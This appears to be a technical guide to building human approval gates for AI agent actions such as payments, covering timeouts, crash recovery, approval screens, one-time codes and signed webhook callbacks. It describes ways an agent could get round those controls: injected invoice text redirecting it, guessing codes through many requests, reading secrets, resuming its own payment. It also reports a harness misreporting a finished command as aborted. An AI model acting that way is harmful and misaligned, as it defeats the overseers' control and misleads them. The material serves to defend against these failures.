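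When the user is also the approver, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return the proposed function and its arguments to the application so the user can approve or reject them. A related option, return of control, gives the application the whole call and lets it modify the call. If the application changes the arguments after the user approves them, the approval no longer matches the action, so any change has to be made before the user is asked.

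Elicitation, a feature of MCP, lets a tool server request input from the user during a call. Vercel, a web hosting company, gives as examples choosing between two accounts and confirming a deletion. Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the question and answer pass through the client, the software that connects the agent to the server. In URL mode, the user opens a web page, and the client never handles what they enter there.

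Only URL mode is suitable for approving a large payment. In form mode, the answer comes from software on the agent's side, and the server can't tell whether a person or a program filled it in. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification also bars form mode for credentials that authorise transactions, which seems to include a one-time code that releases a payment. In URL mode, a web page run by the gate can identify the finance manager independently of the agent. However, NHIMG, a site about machine identities, explains that an "accept" reply from the client only shows that the user went to the page, so the server still has to check whether the approval succeeded.

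A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed how the pause works. Previously, the original call stayed open while the user answered (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). Under the new specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server ends the exchange by replying that it needs input. The client then sends the original call again, and the server recognises it by a value called requestState. According to its list of changes, the revision also removed the message announcing that the user had finished on the web page, so the client learns the outcome only by retrying.

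This makes long waits easier, but it means an approved action normally reaches the server at least twice, the second time from the agent's side. The server should use requestState only to find its own stored copy of the action, and should compare the repeated call's arguments with that copy. Developers will have to support both versions for a while. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, software written with the official TypeScript library keeps using the older version unless its developer opts in.

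Elicitation also lets whoever runs the tool server decide whether to ask. A company that uses an outside supplier's server can't count on being asked about the actions that matter to it, so it still needs its own gate.

Microsoft's toolkit comes closest to a ready-made policy for approvals. A sample rule requires approval from two people within 30 minutes for any deletion or any change to production systems. The project's *Architecture Decision Records* include an accepted decision to "fail closed" on policy errors, which means the toolkit blocks an action if it can't determine whether the rules allow it. When a rule requires two approvers, both must approve the same digest. If anyone edits the action after the first approval, that approval lapses. The gate must also check that the approvers are different people, as Cloudflare's example does by rejecting a second approval from the same user.

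### When nobody answers

If nobody answers, the action shouldn't run. AWS says the usual safe response to a timeout is to block the operation, perhaps after passing the request to a second approver or a manager. Cloudflare's guide suggests a reminder after four hours and escalation after 24.

A timeout blocks the action only if the code checks for it and stops. In Cloudflare's example of timeout handling, the waiting function returns an empty result when time runs out, and the code stops with an error. The guide's basic expense example lacks this check. It prints the approver's name and then processes the expense, so an empty result would let an unapproved expense through. Anyone who copies the example should add the check and test it with a timeout of a few seconds.

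*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) argues instead that an approval request must stay open until a person answers it, as long as the harness is running, because a timeout that refuses the request makes the decision for that person. A harness is the program around a language model that runs its tools and decides what it may do without asking. Joshi built a desktop harness called Crewroom, tested ten others by hand, and wrote down 30 design decisions, including this one, as rules that a developer can test. Four of the five harnesses for which Joshi recorded timeout behaviour wait indefinitely.

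That works for someone at their own computer, who will eventually see the question. But a company's payment request goes stale, since the invoice may be disputed or paid by other means in the meantime. A gate can account for Joshi's point by recording "expired" separately from "refused" and telling the agent which it was. The agent may reasonably resubmit an expired request, but it should stop trying if the finance manager refused. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds.

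Two time limits help. The first is how long the approver has to answer. For the EUR 48,000 payment, it should be long enough to reach the supplier by phone, perhaps until the end of the next working day. The second is how long the approval remains valid. Ten minutes is plenty if the executor is working, and a short limit prevents the payment from going out days later if the executor has been down.

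The gate should also limit how many requests one agent can have open. Otherwise, an agent stuck in a loop could send the approver hundreds of requests. Joshi's rules allow for several open requests but don't set a maximum. A company could start with ten per agent and combine requests with the same digest. When an agent reaches the limit, the gate should refuse new requests and return the reason. If it deleted the oldest requests instead, a series of trivial ones could displace a serious one that somebody was still checking.

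### Crashes, retries and stops

The gate has to keep its requests in a database rather than in a running program's memory, so that a long wait can survive a restart. AWS gives another reason to keep the wait out of the agent's process. On its AgentCore service, an agent that blocks while waiting for an approver stops responding to health checks, and the service ends its session after 15 minutes.

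Joshi found restarts difficult to handle. When Crewroom shut down with a request open, the closing program answered "cancel", and the model later treated this as the person's refusal. Joshi's test for this case still fails, and the paper leaves open whether requests should survive a restart. Requests at a company gate should survive one, because the approver may be about to answer on another device and has no reason to know that a server restarted.

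A crash during the payment is harder to handle. Suppose the executor sends the payment to the bank and fails before saving the bank's reply. If it tries again after restarting, it may pay the supplier twice, for a total of EUR 96,000, but if it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing. Making the approval single-use doesn't solve this, because the approval has already been used in both cases.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the executor sends with the payment and repeats on every retry. A bank that supports such keys recognises the repeat and returns the original result without paying again. The executor proceeds as follows:

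1. It moves the request from approved to executing and saves the key.
2. It sends the payment to the bank with the key.
3. It saves the bank's reply and marks the request as executed or failed.
4. If it restarts and finds a request still marked as executing, it sends the same payment with the same key, or asks the bank what happened to it.

If the bank offers neither option, the executor should mark the request as unknown and leave it for a person to check. Joshi applies the same rule to tools in general. The harness logs an action before starting it, and after a crash it sends the model a message that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating anything. This worked in all three trials in which Joshi killed Crewroom during a command.

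*The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a value that could help with such checks. It combines the approval record, the action's parameters and a single-use number, and it can serve as the identifier in outside systems that let the sender choose one. If the bank stores the value with the payment, the company can later match the bank's entry to a particular approval. The value changes with every approval, so it is more than a digest of the action, despite its name.

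Stopping the agent should withdraw its open requests. Otherwise, someone could stop a misbehaving agent and a colleague could still approve one of its payments an hour later. Under Joshi's rule, a later "allow" must have no effect, and the harness should tell the model that nobody refused the action. Withdrawal worked in tests of Crewroom.

Stopping an agent may not stop an action already under way. In each of three trials, Joshi stopped Crewroom four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect. A payment should be shown as "stopped" only if the executor hadn't yet contacted the bank. Otherwise, the person needs to know that the money may have gone, so that they can ask the bank to recall it.

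These results come from one developer's assessment of their own software. Crewroom met 11 of the 30 rules and failed 14. The assessment didn't test the other five, including the one on approval requests, because it used a mode where nobody was available to approve anything. Joshi tested withdrawal separately, with scripted replies instead of a real model. The figures are weak evidence of how common these faults are elsewhere, but each fault is specific enough for other builders to check for.

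### Checks before relying on the gate

A company can run the following checks with a test copy of the gate and a simulated bank that counts the payments it receives.

| Check | What the tester does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered action | Approves a payment, then changes the account number in the stored copy before the executor runs | No payment, because the digest no longer matches |
| Resubmitted action | Approves a payment, then has the agent submit it again with a different account | A new request that waits for its own approval |
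| Second use | Presents the same approval twice in a row, then twice at the same moment | One payment |
| Expired approval | Approves a payment and keeps the executor switched off until the approval has expired | No payment when the executor starts again |
| No answer | Leaves a request alone until its deadline | No payment, and a record that says "expired" |
| Restart during the wait | Restarts the agent and the gate while a request is held, then approves it | The same action and deadline after the restart, then one payment |
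| Crash during payment | Stops the executor after the bank accepts the payment but before the reply is saved | One payment, even after retries |
| Stop with a request open | Stops the agent, then approves its request | No payment |
| Approval record unavailable | Disconnects the storage for approval records, then approves a payment | No payment |
| Agent's credential | Tries to approve a request with the credential that the agent uses | The gate rejects the attempt |

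Checks that depend on timing need many repetitions because two events may collide only occasionally, so Joshi ran the test of stopping with an open request thirty times. The tester should also judge each result by the simulated bank's count, not the gate's own log, because Crewroom's log would have shown a finished command as aborted.

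## Showing the approver what will happen

A well-built gate ensures that the executor runs exactly the action the gate stored, but the finance manager decides based on what the screen shows. Suppose the stored action pays EUR 48,000 to the new account and the screen shows only the supplier's name and the invoice number. When the manager touches a security key, it signs the digest of the payment to the thief. The signature is valid, the executor's final check passes, and the record shows that the manager approved an account number they never saw.

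A stronger authenticator makes it harder for someone else to answer in the manager's place, but it doesn't change what the manager knew. It may even do some harm, because an investigator will probably trust a signed approval more than a click. Gervais therefore treats the approval screen as part of the system's security, and notes that a biometric sensor can't fix a misleading screen.

An approval screen can mislead by leaving out information, even if everything it shows is true. Approval requests with too little information contributed to 31 of the 290 coding-agent incidents described earlier.

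### What agents show today

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, most of them for writing software. Of the 15 that pause for approval, most request it for one command or tool call at a time. A few request approval for a whole plan, a set of file changes or wider permissions. The table lists the kinds of display the survey found and what each would show the finance manager if a payment agent used it.

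| What the approver sees | Examples | What the finance manager would learn |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question, such as "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT when it calls an outside service; Manus | The agent wants to do something |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code's manual prompts | The amount, payee and account number, but not that the account is new |
| The command with an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI when the agent wants wider permissions | Perhaps that the account is new, if the explanation covers it |
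| Changes to a file, line by line | Claude Code for file edits; Devin for finished code | The old account number and the new one |
| An outline plan | Devin | The agent intends to pay some invoices |
| A summary that opens to show more | Cursor's administrator settings; GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Whatever the summary includes, and the rest if the manager opens it |

The most common display is a raw command on a single line. The fullest displays accompany file changes and plans, which people see much less often. The survey relied on public documentation, and some products have changed since April. Claude Code, for example, now uses a model to review most actions.

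A raw call can be complete and accurate but still give the approver too little information. The call for the EUR 48,000 payment contains the amount, the supplier and the full account number, but it doesn't show that this number differs from the one on file. The finance manager could read every character and miss the fraud, because few people know a supplier's account number by heart. Programmers' tools handle the same problem by showing the old text next to the new.

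### What the law requires for payments

Banks faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. EU law requires strong customer authentication, meaning at least two kinds of evidence of the customer's identity, for many online payments. Article 5 of the detailed rules, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, also requires dynamic linking. The bank or other payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it.

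The article also requires the provider to protect the integrity of the displayed information until the payer has used the code. Otherwise, the code could be correctly tied to a payment even though the payer was shown the wrong details.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, an answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), says that payers should be able to check the list of payees if they wish, and that the provider must link the code to every payee on it. So a bank can apparently require a click to see the list. An approval gate should be stricter, because the agent compiled the list and perhaps nobody has read it. At a minimum, the first view should show any account the company hasn't paid before.

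Article 5 refers to "the payee" but doesn't specify whether a name is enough. A name isn't enough for the EUR 48,000 payment, so the gate has to show the account number too.

These rules apply to payment providers, not to a company's internal approval process. But the same principle applies there if "amount and payee" is replaced with "every detail that determines what the action does". For the confidential file in his example, Gervais lists the file, the recipient, the access the recipient will get, and whether that access is temporary.

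The EU is replacing the directive behind the rules. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Letting the browser show the details

A bank that displays payment details on a web page has to trust the page. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard from the main standards body for the web, gives the job to the browser instead. A purchase from an online shop works as follows:

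1. The bank gives the shop a fresh challenge and the identifiers of the customer's registered passkeys.
2. The shop's page passes these to the browser with the payee, the amount and the card or other means of payment.
3. The browser displays the details in its own window and asks the customer to accept them.
4. The customer's device checks who is using it, then signs the challenge together with the details.
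5. The bank verifies the signature and compares the signed details with the payment it expects.

The comparison in the last step would expose a shop that gave the bank one amount and the browser another. Malicious code on the shop's page can't skip the browser's display or change the signed details. The signed data also records whether a logo failed to load, so the bank knows that the customer didn't see it. Ordinary passkeys have no equivalent to these protections. W3C notes that regulators may want evidence that the payer saw the details.

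The standard isn't finished. It became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage in the process, in June 2023 (W3C, 2023). The version of 2 July 2026 is still a Candidate Recommendation Draft, and it can't advance until two independent browser implementations work interchangeably. A site that uses the standard needs another method for customers whose browsers don't support it.

It would also do little to protect the EUR 48,000 payment. The draft has fields for the payee's name and web address but none for the account number, so a payment to the supplier and one to the thief would look the same. The draft doesn't cover actions other than payments, such as deleting files. It protects the display from web pages but not from software that operates the browser, and it includes a mode for automated testing in which the browser behaves as if the customer had accepted. The approver therefore needs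 a browser that the agent can't control, whichever display the company uses.

### Writing the screen

For most agent actions, then, the gate has to show the details on a page of its own. Five rules cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Generate the facts from the stored action. Ordinary code should fill in a fixed template from the same copy of the action that the gate uses for the action digest. If a tool gains an argument that the template doesn't cover, the gate should display it anyway or block the request.
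2. Name every recipient, including anyone copied on an email. For a mailing list, give the number of members and say whether any are outside the company. For a payment, give the full account number.
3. State the amount and whether the company can undo the action. The amount may be a number of files or customers instead of a sum of money. Someone at the company should write the line about undoing it in advance for each tool, because an agent may get this wrong.
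4. Point out what is unusual, using the company's own records, and say which rule sent the action for approval.
5. Put the agent's explanation in a separate box below the facts, and label it as the agent's. The gate should display it as plain text, so that nothing in it can pass for part of the gate's own screen.

In an October 2026 comparison by Kodathala and colleagues, simulated approvers that checked each request against the task approved 54% of harmful actions when the agent wrote the approval screen and 3% when the approval gate generated the screen from the action.

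The finance manager needs the agent's explanation as well as the facts, because the facts alone don't show why the account has changed, and the manager needs to check that reason. Gervais would also let the agent explain its recommendation, but not in place of the facts.

Here is a poor screen for the EUR 48,000 payment:

```
The payments agent needs your approval

I'm ready to pay invoice INV-2207 from Example Supplies, one of our regular suppliers. I have checked the details against their latest message. The invoice is due today.

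[ Approve ]    [ Always allow ]    [ Refuse ]
```

Every sentence in this request could be true. The invoice is genuine, and the agent did check the details against the latest message, which the thief sent. But the agent wrote the request and left out the amount, the account number and the fact that the account is new. The deadline encourages the approver to say yes quickly. Choosing "Always allow" would be worse, since it could release later payments to the same account without another request.

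A better screen might look like this:

```
PAY EUR 48,000.00 TO A NEW ACCOUNT

Supplier         Example Supplies
Pay to           DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00   (never paid before)
Account on file  IE29 AIBK 9311 5212 3456 78   (last paid 2 September)
Name check       Account holder does not match "Example Supplies"
Invoice          INV-2207                      [ view invoice ]
Undo             Not reliably. We can only ask the bank to recall it.
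Why you're asked First payment to this account
Before you pay   Phone the supplier on the number in our records
Answer by        17:00 tomorrow, or the request expires

THE AGENT'S EXPLANATION (not checked)
The supplier wrote on Monday to say it has changed banks.
I have used the new account from that message.

[ Refuse ]    [ Pay EUR 48,000.00 to the new account ]
```

The heading contains the two most important facts, in case the manager reads nothing else. The account on file comes from the company's supplier records, which the agent can't edit. The approve button repeats what will happen, so the manager can't mistake it for a button that closes a message. The deadline leaves time for the phone call.

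For the name check, the bank compares the supplier's name with the account holder's. Banks and other payment providers in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers. The gate can show the result if the bank lets it run the check before the payment. The screen should advise phoning the supplier even if the names match, because a thief may have opened an account under a similar name.

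### What a fuller screen costs

A fuller screen takes longer to read. The earlier table gives reading times of 8 and 33 seconds per action, so the extra information might add about 25 seconds, though the two times come from different tasks. That would total nearly three hours a day for the company with 400 actions, but only about seven minutes if it used full screens just for the 16 unusual ones. Full screens are therefore practical if the gate has already filtered out the actions that don't need them.

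Fuller screens may also lead people to refuse harmless requests, because an unfamiliar detail or a warning can look like a reason to say no. When Kodathala and colleagues showed the generated screen to language models acting as approvers, the models refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. This available figure is weak evidence, because no people took part and most of the refusals came from a flaw in the test material.

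If the approver mistakenly refuses the EUR 48,000 payment, the supplier only waits another day or two and somebody makes a phone call. A mistaken approval could lose the whole sum, so it makes sense to accept quite a few unnecessary refusals of payments to new accounts. Accepting them makes less sense for, say, an internal change that anyone can reverse, but most of those changes shouldn't reach an approver at all.

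A refusal causes less delay if the approver can say what was wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that a few products let people do more than approve or refuse. Devin lets them comment on a plan, and LangChain, the maker of LangGraph, lets them edit a call before approving it. A finance manager who could write "use the account on file" would soon receive a corrected payment to approve.

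The company can also shorten the screen by putting some details behind a link, but it should assume that busy approvers won't open it. The first view should therefore show anything that could redirect the money, increase the loss or widen someone's access. The invoice itself and the payment's reference text can usually go behind the link.

Approvers may still misread a screen that follows all these rules. Gervais recommends measuring comprehension, errors and delay as well as resistance to misuse. A simple way to measure comprehension is to give approvers a practice request, close the screen once they approve or reject it, and ask where the money was going and whether the company had paid that account before. If several can't say, the screen needs more work, even if they all made the right decision.

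## Approving with a one-time code (TOTP)

A good approval screen shows the finance manager what will happen, but anyone at the manager's unlocked laptop can press the button. The gate therefore needs evidence that the manager is the one answering. It can easily get some evidence by asking for the six-digit code from an authenticator app, which many people already use to log in. The app usually generates the code with TOTP (time-based one-time password), and the gate checks it by repeating the app's calculation.

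### How the app calculates the code

TOTP is a variant of HOTP, an older method that calculates each code from a secret and a counter. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, replaced the counter with the time. It works as follows:

1. At enrolment, the gate generates a random secret and gives the app a copy, usually as a QR code.
2. To make a code, the app takes the number of seconds since the start of 1970 (UTC), divides it by 30 and drops the remainder. The result goes up by one every 30 seconds.
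3. The app combines this number with the secret using HMAC-SHA-1, a way of hashing data together with a key. The output is 20 bytes long.
4. The app picks four of the 20 bytes and reads them as one large number.
5. The last six digits of that number are the code.

Steps 4 and 5 are known as truncation. *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which the last byte of the output is 5a in hexadecimal. The second digit, a, stands for 10, so the app skips the first ten bytes and takes the next four, 50 ef 7f 19. It sets the first bit to zero so that no processor treats the value as negative, though here that bit is already zero. In decimal, the four bytes are 1,357,872,921, and the code is its last six digits, 872921.

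TOTP also allows the longer hash functions SHA-256 and SHA-512, which a builder can easily implement incorrectly. In the HOTP description, the position comes from byte 19, counting from zero, but Gaya (2021) points out in *RFC Errata* that this is the last byte only with SHA-1. The TOTP document includes sample codes for all three hash functions, which a builder can use to check new software.

Those samples also show that the code changes as soon as a new 30-second step begins. With the test secret and SHA-1, the last six digits are 081804 at 01:58:29 UTC on 18 March 2005 and 050471 two seconds later.

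The gate usually accepts codes from neighbouring steps too, because the approver needs time to type and the phone's clock may be slightly wrong. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing at most one extra step for delay. In their example for a clock that has drifted, the server accepts codes from the current step and the two before it, so a code can still work almost 90 seconds after the app first shows it.

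### Why the gate must limit wrong codes

There are only a million six-digit codes, so someone could simply guess. The HOTP document gives the chance of success as approximately

```
accepted steps × attempts ÷ number of possible codes
```

If the gate accepts codes from three time steps and allows five attempts, the chance of guessing a valid code is 3 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000, or 15 in a million. The chance rises in proportion to the number of attempts. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance on authentication (SP 800-63B-4), allows at most 100 failures in a row, after which the system must disable the authenticator.

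| Attempts allowed | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0015%, or 1 in about 67,000 |
| 100 | 0.03%, or 1 in about 3,300 |
| One a second for a whole day | about 23% |

The gate should count wrong codes per approver, not per request. Otherwise an agent could get more guesses by creating more requests. With five attempts per request, 200 open requests would allow 1,000 guesses. M'Raihi and colleagues likewise say that a limit on login attempts has to apply across all of a user's sessions.

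NIST also recommends resetting the count after a correct code. This suits someone who logs in once a day, but an approver may enter ten correct codes a day, resetting the count each time. An attacker who made four guesses before each correct code would get 10,000 guesses over 250 working days, with about a 3% chance of success. A gate should therefore also keep a longer-term count that correct codes don't reset, and alert the approver to wrong codes.

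A strict limit on failed attempts makes it easier for an attacker to lock out the real approver. A wait that grows with each failure reduces this problem. The HOTP document gives the example of 5 seconds after the first failure and 10 after the second, and NIST's example starts at 30 seconds and rises to an hour. A lockout at an approval gate delays payments but doesn't release any, so a company can probably accept a low limit.

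### A gate that uses codes

*Approvals & TOTP Second Factor* documents how LibreFang, software for running agents, uses one-time codes for approvals. In its sample settings, an agent needs approval to run shell commands, write or delete files, or apply patches. Codes are off by default, and the operator can turn them on for approvals, for logging in to the dashboard, or for both. The operator can then list the tools that need a code. If the list is empty, every action that waits for approval needs one.

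The approver opens a request in the dashboard, sees the agent, the tool, the risk level and the full arguments, and types the code. The log records whether the approver used a code. The stated aim is to stop someone who steals an API token, the credential that lets a program send commands to LibreFang, from causing damage with the token alone.

One code can still cover several actions. The dashboard disables its batch-approve button when codes are on, to prevent mass approval with a single stolen code. But programs can use a LibreFang command that approves every open request in a session with one code. The grace period setting also allows further approvals in the same session without a code for 30 seconds after a correct one.

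These shortcuts are understandable, because each code works only once and the approver has to wait for the next. In the earlier example, where each approver answers 23 requests a day, entering a separate code for each request would take at least 11 minutes. But the wait mainly slows down people who approve without reading. An approver who spends 33 seconds reading each request would hardly notice it, because a new code would be ready by then.

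The batch command is too broad for payments because it covers whatever is open when it runs, which could include a EUR 48,000 payment that arrived after the approver last looked at the queue. If a gate allows batches, the approval should list the digest of each action the approver saw, and the gate should leave everything else waiting. The gate should also require a new code for each large payment, with no grace period.

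A LibreFang request can stay open for five minutes at most, which is too short for the finance manager to reach a supplier by phone. By default, LibreFang rejects a request that times out. The operator can change this to treat a timeout as approval, so that the action goes ahead even if the approver never enters a code.

At enrolment, LibreFang also issues ten recovery codes for an approver who loses their phone. Each works once, wherever a normal code is accepted, so it can approve an action or remove the second factor. Unlike a normal code, it doesn't expire after a minute or two. LibreFang advises keeping the list in a password manager, away from the API token, because a thief who had both could approve actions freely. A payment gate could be stricter and accept recovery codes only for enrolling a new device.

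LibreFang's other hardening advice includes:

- requiring codes for both approvals and logins on any installation that a network can reach
- requiring codes for shell commands, file deletions and patches, even if other tools need only a click
- exempting only the company's own automation from approval requests, and only for low-risk tools
- replacing the key that encrypts the stored secrets after a suspected break-in, which forces approvers to enrol again

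The second item leaves out writing files. A company should probably add it, because overwriting a file can destroy as much as deleting it.

### The code doesn't depend on the action

The main limit of TOTP is that a correct code doesn't show which payment the finance manager meant to approve. The code depends only on the secret and the time, so at any given moment it is the same for a EUR 100 payment to a known supplier and a EUR 48,000 payment to a thief.

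The gate itself has to bind each code to one request. Each approval page should cover a single request, and the gate should save that request's identifier and action digest when it accepts the code. It should also mark the code as used so that nobody can enter it for another request. A company can test this by opening two payment requests, approving one, and immediately entering the same code for the other. The gate should refuse the second attempt, and the executor should make only the first payment.

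If the gate does all this correctly, each approval is valid for one action. However, the gate's own record is the only evidence of the match, and a code made from a shared secret adds little to that evidence in a dispute.

### Keeping the secret and the code from the agent

An agent that can read the secret can calculate every future code, so the authenticator app should be on a phone or another device that the agent can't control. LibreFang lists the password manager 1Password among the suitable apps, but people often run password managers on their computers too, and an agent operating the same computer may be able to get the code. The QR code from enrolment also contains the secret, so an agent that can open a screenshot of it in a shared folder can generate valid codes.

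The gate's copy of the secret needs the same care. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend encrypting the secrets, decrypting one only when checking a code, and letting only the programs involved in that check access them. LibreFang encrypts its stored secrets but also runs the agents, so a company using it should confirm, from the account the agent's tools run under, that those tools can't read the encryption key or change the approval settings.

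Where the approver types the code matters just as much. If the finance manager types it in the chat where the agent asked for approval, the agent has a valid code that it could submit with a different payment, perhaps because text hidden in an invoice has redirected it. The manager should instead type the code on the gate's own page, in a browser that the agent doesn't operate.

NIST identifies the same weakness in logins. It considers a method phishing-resistant if it prevents an impostor from obtaining a usable proof even if the user doesn't notice the deception. NIST doesn't count typed codes as phishing-resistant because they aren't tied to the session in which the user types them. A fake site can ask for a code and pass it to the real site while it is still valid. According to NIST, phishing-resistant methods avoid this problem by removing the need to type a code.

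The guidelines define three levels of assurance for government systems. Systems at the middle level must offer users a phishing-resistant option, and those at the highest level must require one, so a typed code can't meet the highest level. Companies outside government don't have to follow these rules, but their approvers can fall for a fake page just as easily.

NIST credits one-time codes with resisting replay, because the verifier accepts each code only once, and with requiring a deliberate response to an authentication request, because the user must type the code. If the gate rejects the manager's code as already used, someone may have stolen it and used it first, so the gate should warn the manager and, if there is still time, stop the action it approved.

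### Calculating the code from the payment

A different kind of code can depend on the action being approved. *OCRA* (M'Raihi, Rydell and colleagues, 2011) extends HOTP by adding a challenge to the calculation. The challenge can be random or come from the data that the user is approving. By default, the challenge has up to eight digits.

For the EUR 48,000 payment, the gate could use the last eight digits of the account number:

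1. The approval page asks the finance manager to enter 32013000, the end of the new account number, on a separate device.
2. The device calculates a six-digit code from its secret and those digits.
3. The manager types the code into the approval page.
4. The gate repeats the calculation using the account number in the stored payment, and accepts the approval only if the codes match.

If someone changes those digits of the account number after the approval, the code no longer matches. If the manager copies the digits from the company's supplier records instead of the page, the code would also fail for a payment to the thief's account, because the account on file ends in 12345678.

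This version doesn't protect the amount. The gate could use a longer challenge, since OCRA allows up to 64 characters, but the manager would have to type it. It could instead shorten the action digest to eight digits. The digits would depend on every detail of the payment but mean nothing to the manager, who would again have to trust the page. There are only 100 million eight-digit challenges, so different payments can share one. The gate should therefore mix in a random request identifier that the agent can't predict, and still compare the full digest before paying.

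M'Raihi and colleagues also warn about replay. If the calculation includes neither a counter nor the time, the same challenge produces the same code, so an old code could be reused to approve a second payment to the same account. Including a random identifier in the challenge also prevents this.

For the extra protection, the approver types eight digits into the device and six into the page, compared with six in total for TOTP. An ordinary TOTP app has nowhere to enter a challenge, so the company needs a special app or a device with a keypad. At eight requests a day, an approver would type 112 digits, which seems tolerable, but at 200 requests it would be 2,800. OCRA therefore suits a gate that sends people only a few serious actions.

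OCRA codes still don't meet NIST's definition of phishing resistance, because the approver types them. A fake page could show a challenge for the thief's payment and collect the code. But the stolen code would work only for that challenge, and a careful manager might notice that the digits don't belong to the supplier's account.

### The case for TOTP

Despite these limits, TOTP is a clear improvement on accepting "yes" in a chat. Anyone or anything able to post from the approver's account can send a "yes", including a colleague at an unlocked laptop or a program with a stolen token. To send a valid code, they would also need access to the secret, barring a very unlikely correct guess.

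TOTP is also cheap and easy to introduce. Many apps support it, the approver needs no special hardware, and the phone can be offline because the app uses only the secret and the phone's clock. M'Raihi and colleagues wrote in 2005 that people often preferred one-time codes to stronger methods because a separate code device needed no software on the user's computer and worked with any machine.

A code entered on the gate's own page is often enough for deleting files on a test server or making small payments under a firm daily limit. The EUR 48,000 payment needs more protection, because an attacker with a convincing fake page could capture the manager's code and use it to approve a different payment. If the company has only TOTP, it could require a second approver for payments of that size, with a separate secret on a separate phone.

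## Approving through a webhook or other out-of-band callback

A one-time code works only when the finance manager has the gate's page open. The manager may be in a meeting when the agent proposes the EUR 48,000 payment, so the gate has to send an approval request and collect the answer later. Both messages should travel out-of-band, over a channel separate from the agent's. Otherwise, the agent could suppress the request or alter the answer.

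Developers often use webhooks for this, as they do for many other messages between services. For example, the payment company Stripe sends them to tell a business that a customer's bank has confirmed a payment.

### The notice and the callback

People use the word "webhook" both for the notice that asks for a decision and for the callback that returns it. A forged notice can waste the manager's time or lead to a fake page, but a forged callback can release the money directly. If the company runs a separate approval application, the messages for the EUR 48,000 payment go as follows:

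1. The gate stores the payment as held and creates a resume token, a random value that identifies the paused workflow.
2. The gate sends the application a notice with the request's identifier and the payment details.
3. The application emails the finance manager that a payment is waiting.
4. The manager signs in to the application, reads the request, phones the supplier and refuses the payment.
5. The application sends the gate a callback with the request's identifier, the action digest and the decision.
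6. The gate checks the callback and changes the request from held to refused.

The agent must never receive the resume token, because it might then be able to resume its own payment. In the Step Functions design described earlier, the approval application holds both the token and the credentials for using it. AWS lists a queue, a reviewer's mailbox and a webhook as ways to deliver the token. The mailbox is the riskiest, since anyone who can read the email has the token. A company that builds its own gate can avoid sending the token by keeping it in the gate's database and looking it up when a callback arrives with the request's identifier.

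### Checking a callback

The gate's callback address is often open to the whole internet, so anyone could send it a message that says "approved". The usual protection is a signature based on a secret that the sender and the gate share. Svix's *Verifying Webhooks Manually*, from a company that delivers webhooks for other businesses, describes the method. OpenAI's *Webhooks* uses the same three headers under a specification called Standard Webhooks. The manager's refusal might arrive like this, with the long values left out:

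```
webhook-id: msg_5530
webhook-timestamp: 1791387000
webhook-signature: v1,(44 characters)

{"request":"REQ-8841","action_digest":"(64 digits)","decision":"refused","approver":"finance.manager"}
```

The timestamp stands for 15:30 UTC on 7 October 2026. To make the signature, the application joins the message identifier, the timestamp and the body with full stops:

```
msg_5530.1791387000.{"request":"REQ-8841","action_digest":"(64 digits)","decision":"refused","approver":"finance.manager"}
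```

It then runs this text through HMAC with SHA-256, using the shared secret as the key. The gate repeats the calculation and compares the results. If anyone changes "refused" to "approved" on the way, the signatures won't match. Svix recommends a comparison that takes the same time wherever the first difference falls, because an attacker could otherwise use the gate's response times to learn about the correct signature.

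The gate has to calculate the signature from the body exactly as it arrived. Many web frameworks read JSON and write it out again with different spacing, and Stripe warns that any such change makes verification fail. Svix publishes a sample secret, message and signature for testing code. The sample dates from November 2024, so it should pass the signature check and fail the time check.

A signature alone doesn't stop replay, so the gate compares the timestamp with its own clock and rejects the message if the difference is too large. According to Svix, the specification leaves the limit to the developer, and most software uses five minutes. With that limit, the gate would accept the refusal above until 15:35. The signature must cover the timestamp, or an attacker could put a new time on an old message.

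A copy sent within the five minutes would still pass the time check, so the gate also records each message identifier and ignores any it has already processed. Svix says a receiver needs to keep identifiers only for as long as the time limit, because the time check rejects older copies.

That is enough to stop replays but not to recognise genuine retries. If the gate processes a callback but its reply gets lost, the sender tries again. Svix gives the retry the same identifier but a new timestamp, so a retry an hour later passes the time check. OpenAI retries for up to 72 hours. A gate that deleted identifiers after ten minutes would treat a later retry as a new decision.

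If the request has already left the "held" state, a retried message does no harm, and the gate simply acknowledges it. The gate should still keep message identifiers for the sender's full retry period so that its log labels retries correctly.

Stripe and OpenAI both tell receivers to reply quickly and leave slow work until afterwards. A gate should still save the manager's decision before it replies, because the sender stops retrying once it gets a success code, and a crash between replying and saving would lose the decision.

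### A signed callback doesn't identify a person

A valid signature shows that the message came from a service that knows the secret. OpenAI likewise says only that its webhook signatures let a receiver verify that a message came from OpenAI. In the example, the approval application put "finance.manager" in the body. If it put the same name there for everyone, as Cloudflare's sample interface does with "admin", every signature would still be valid.

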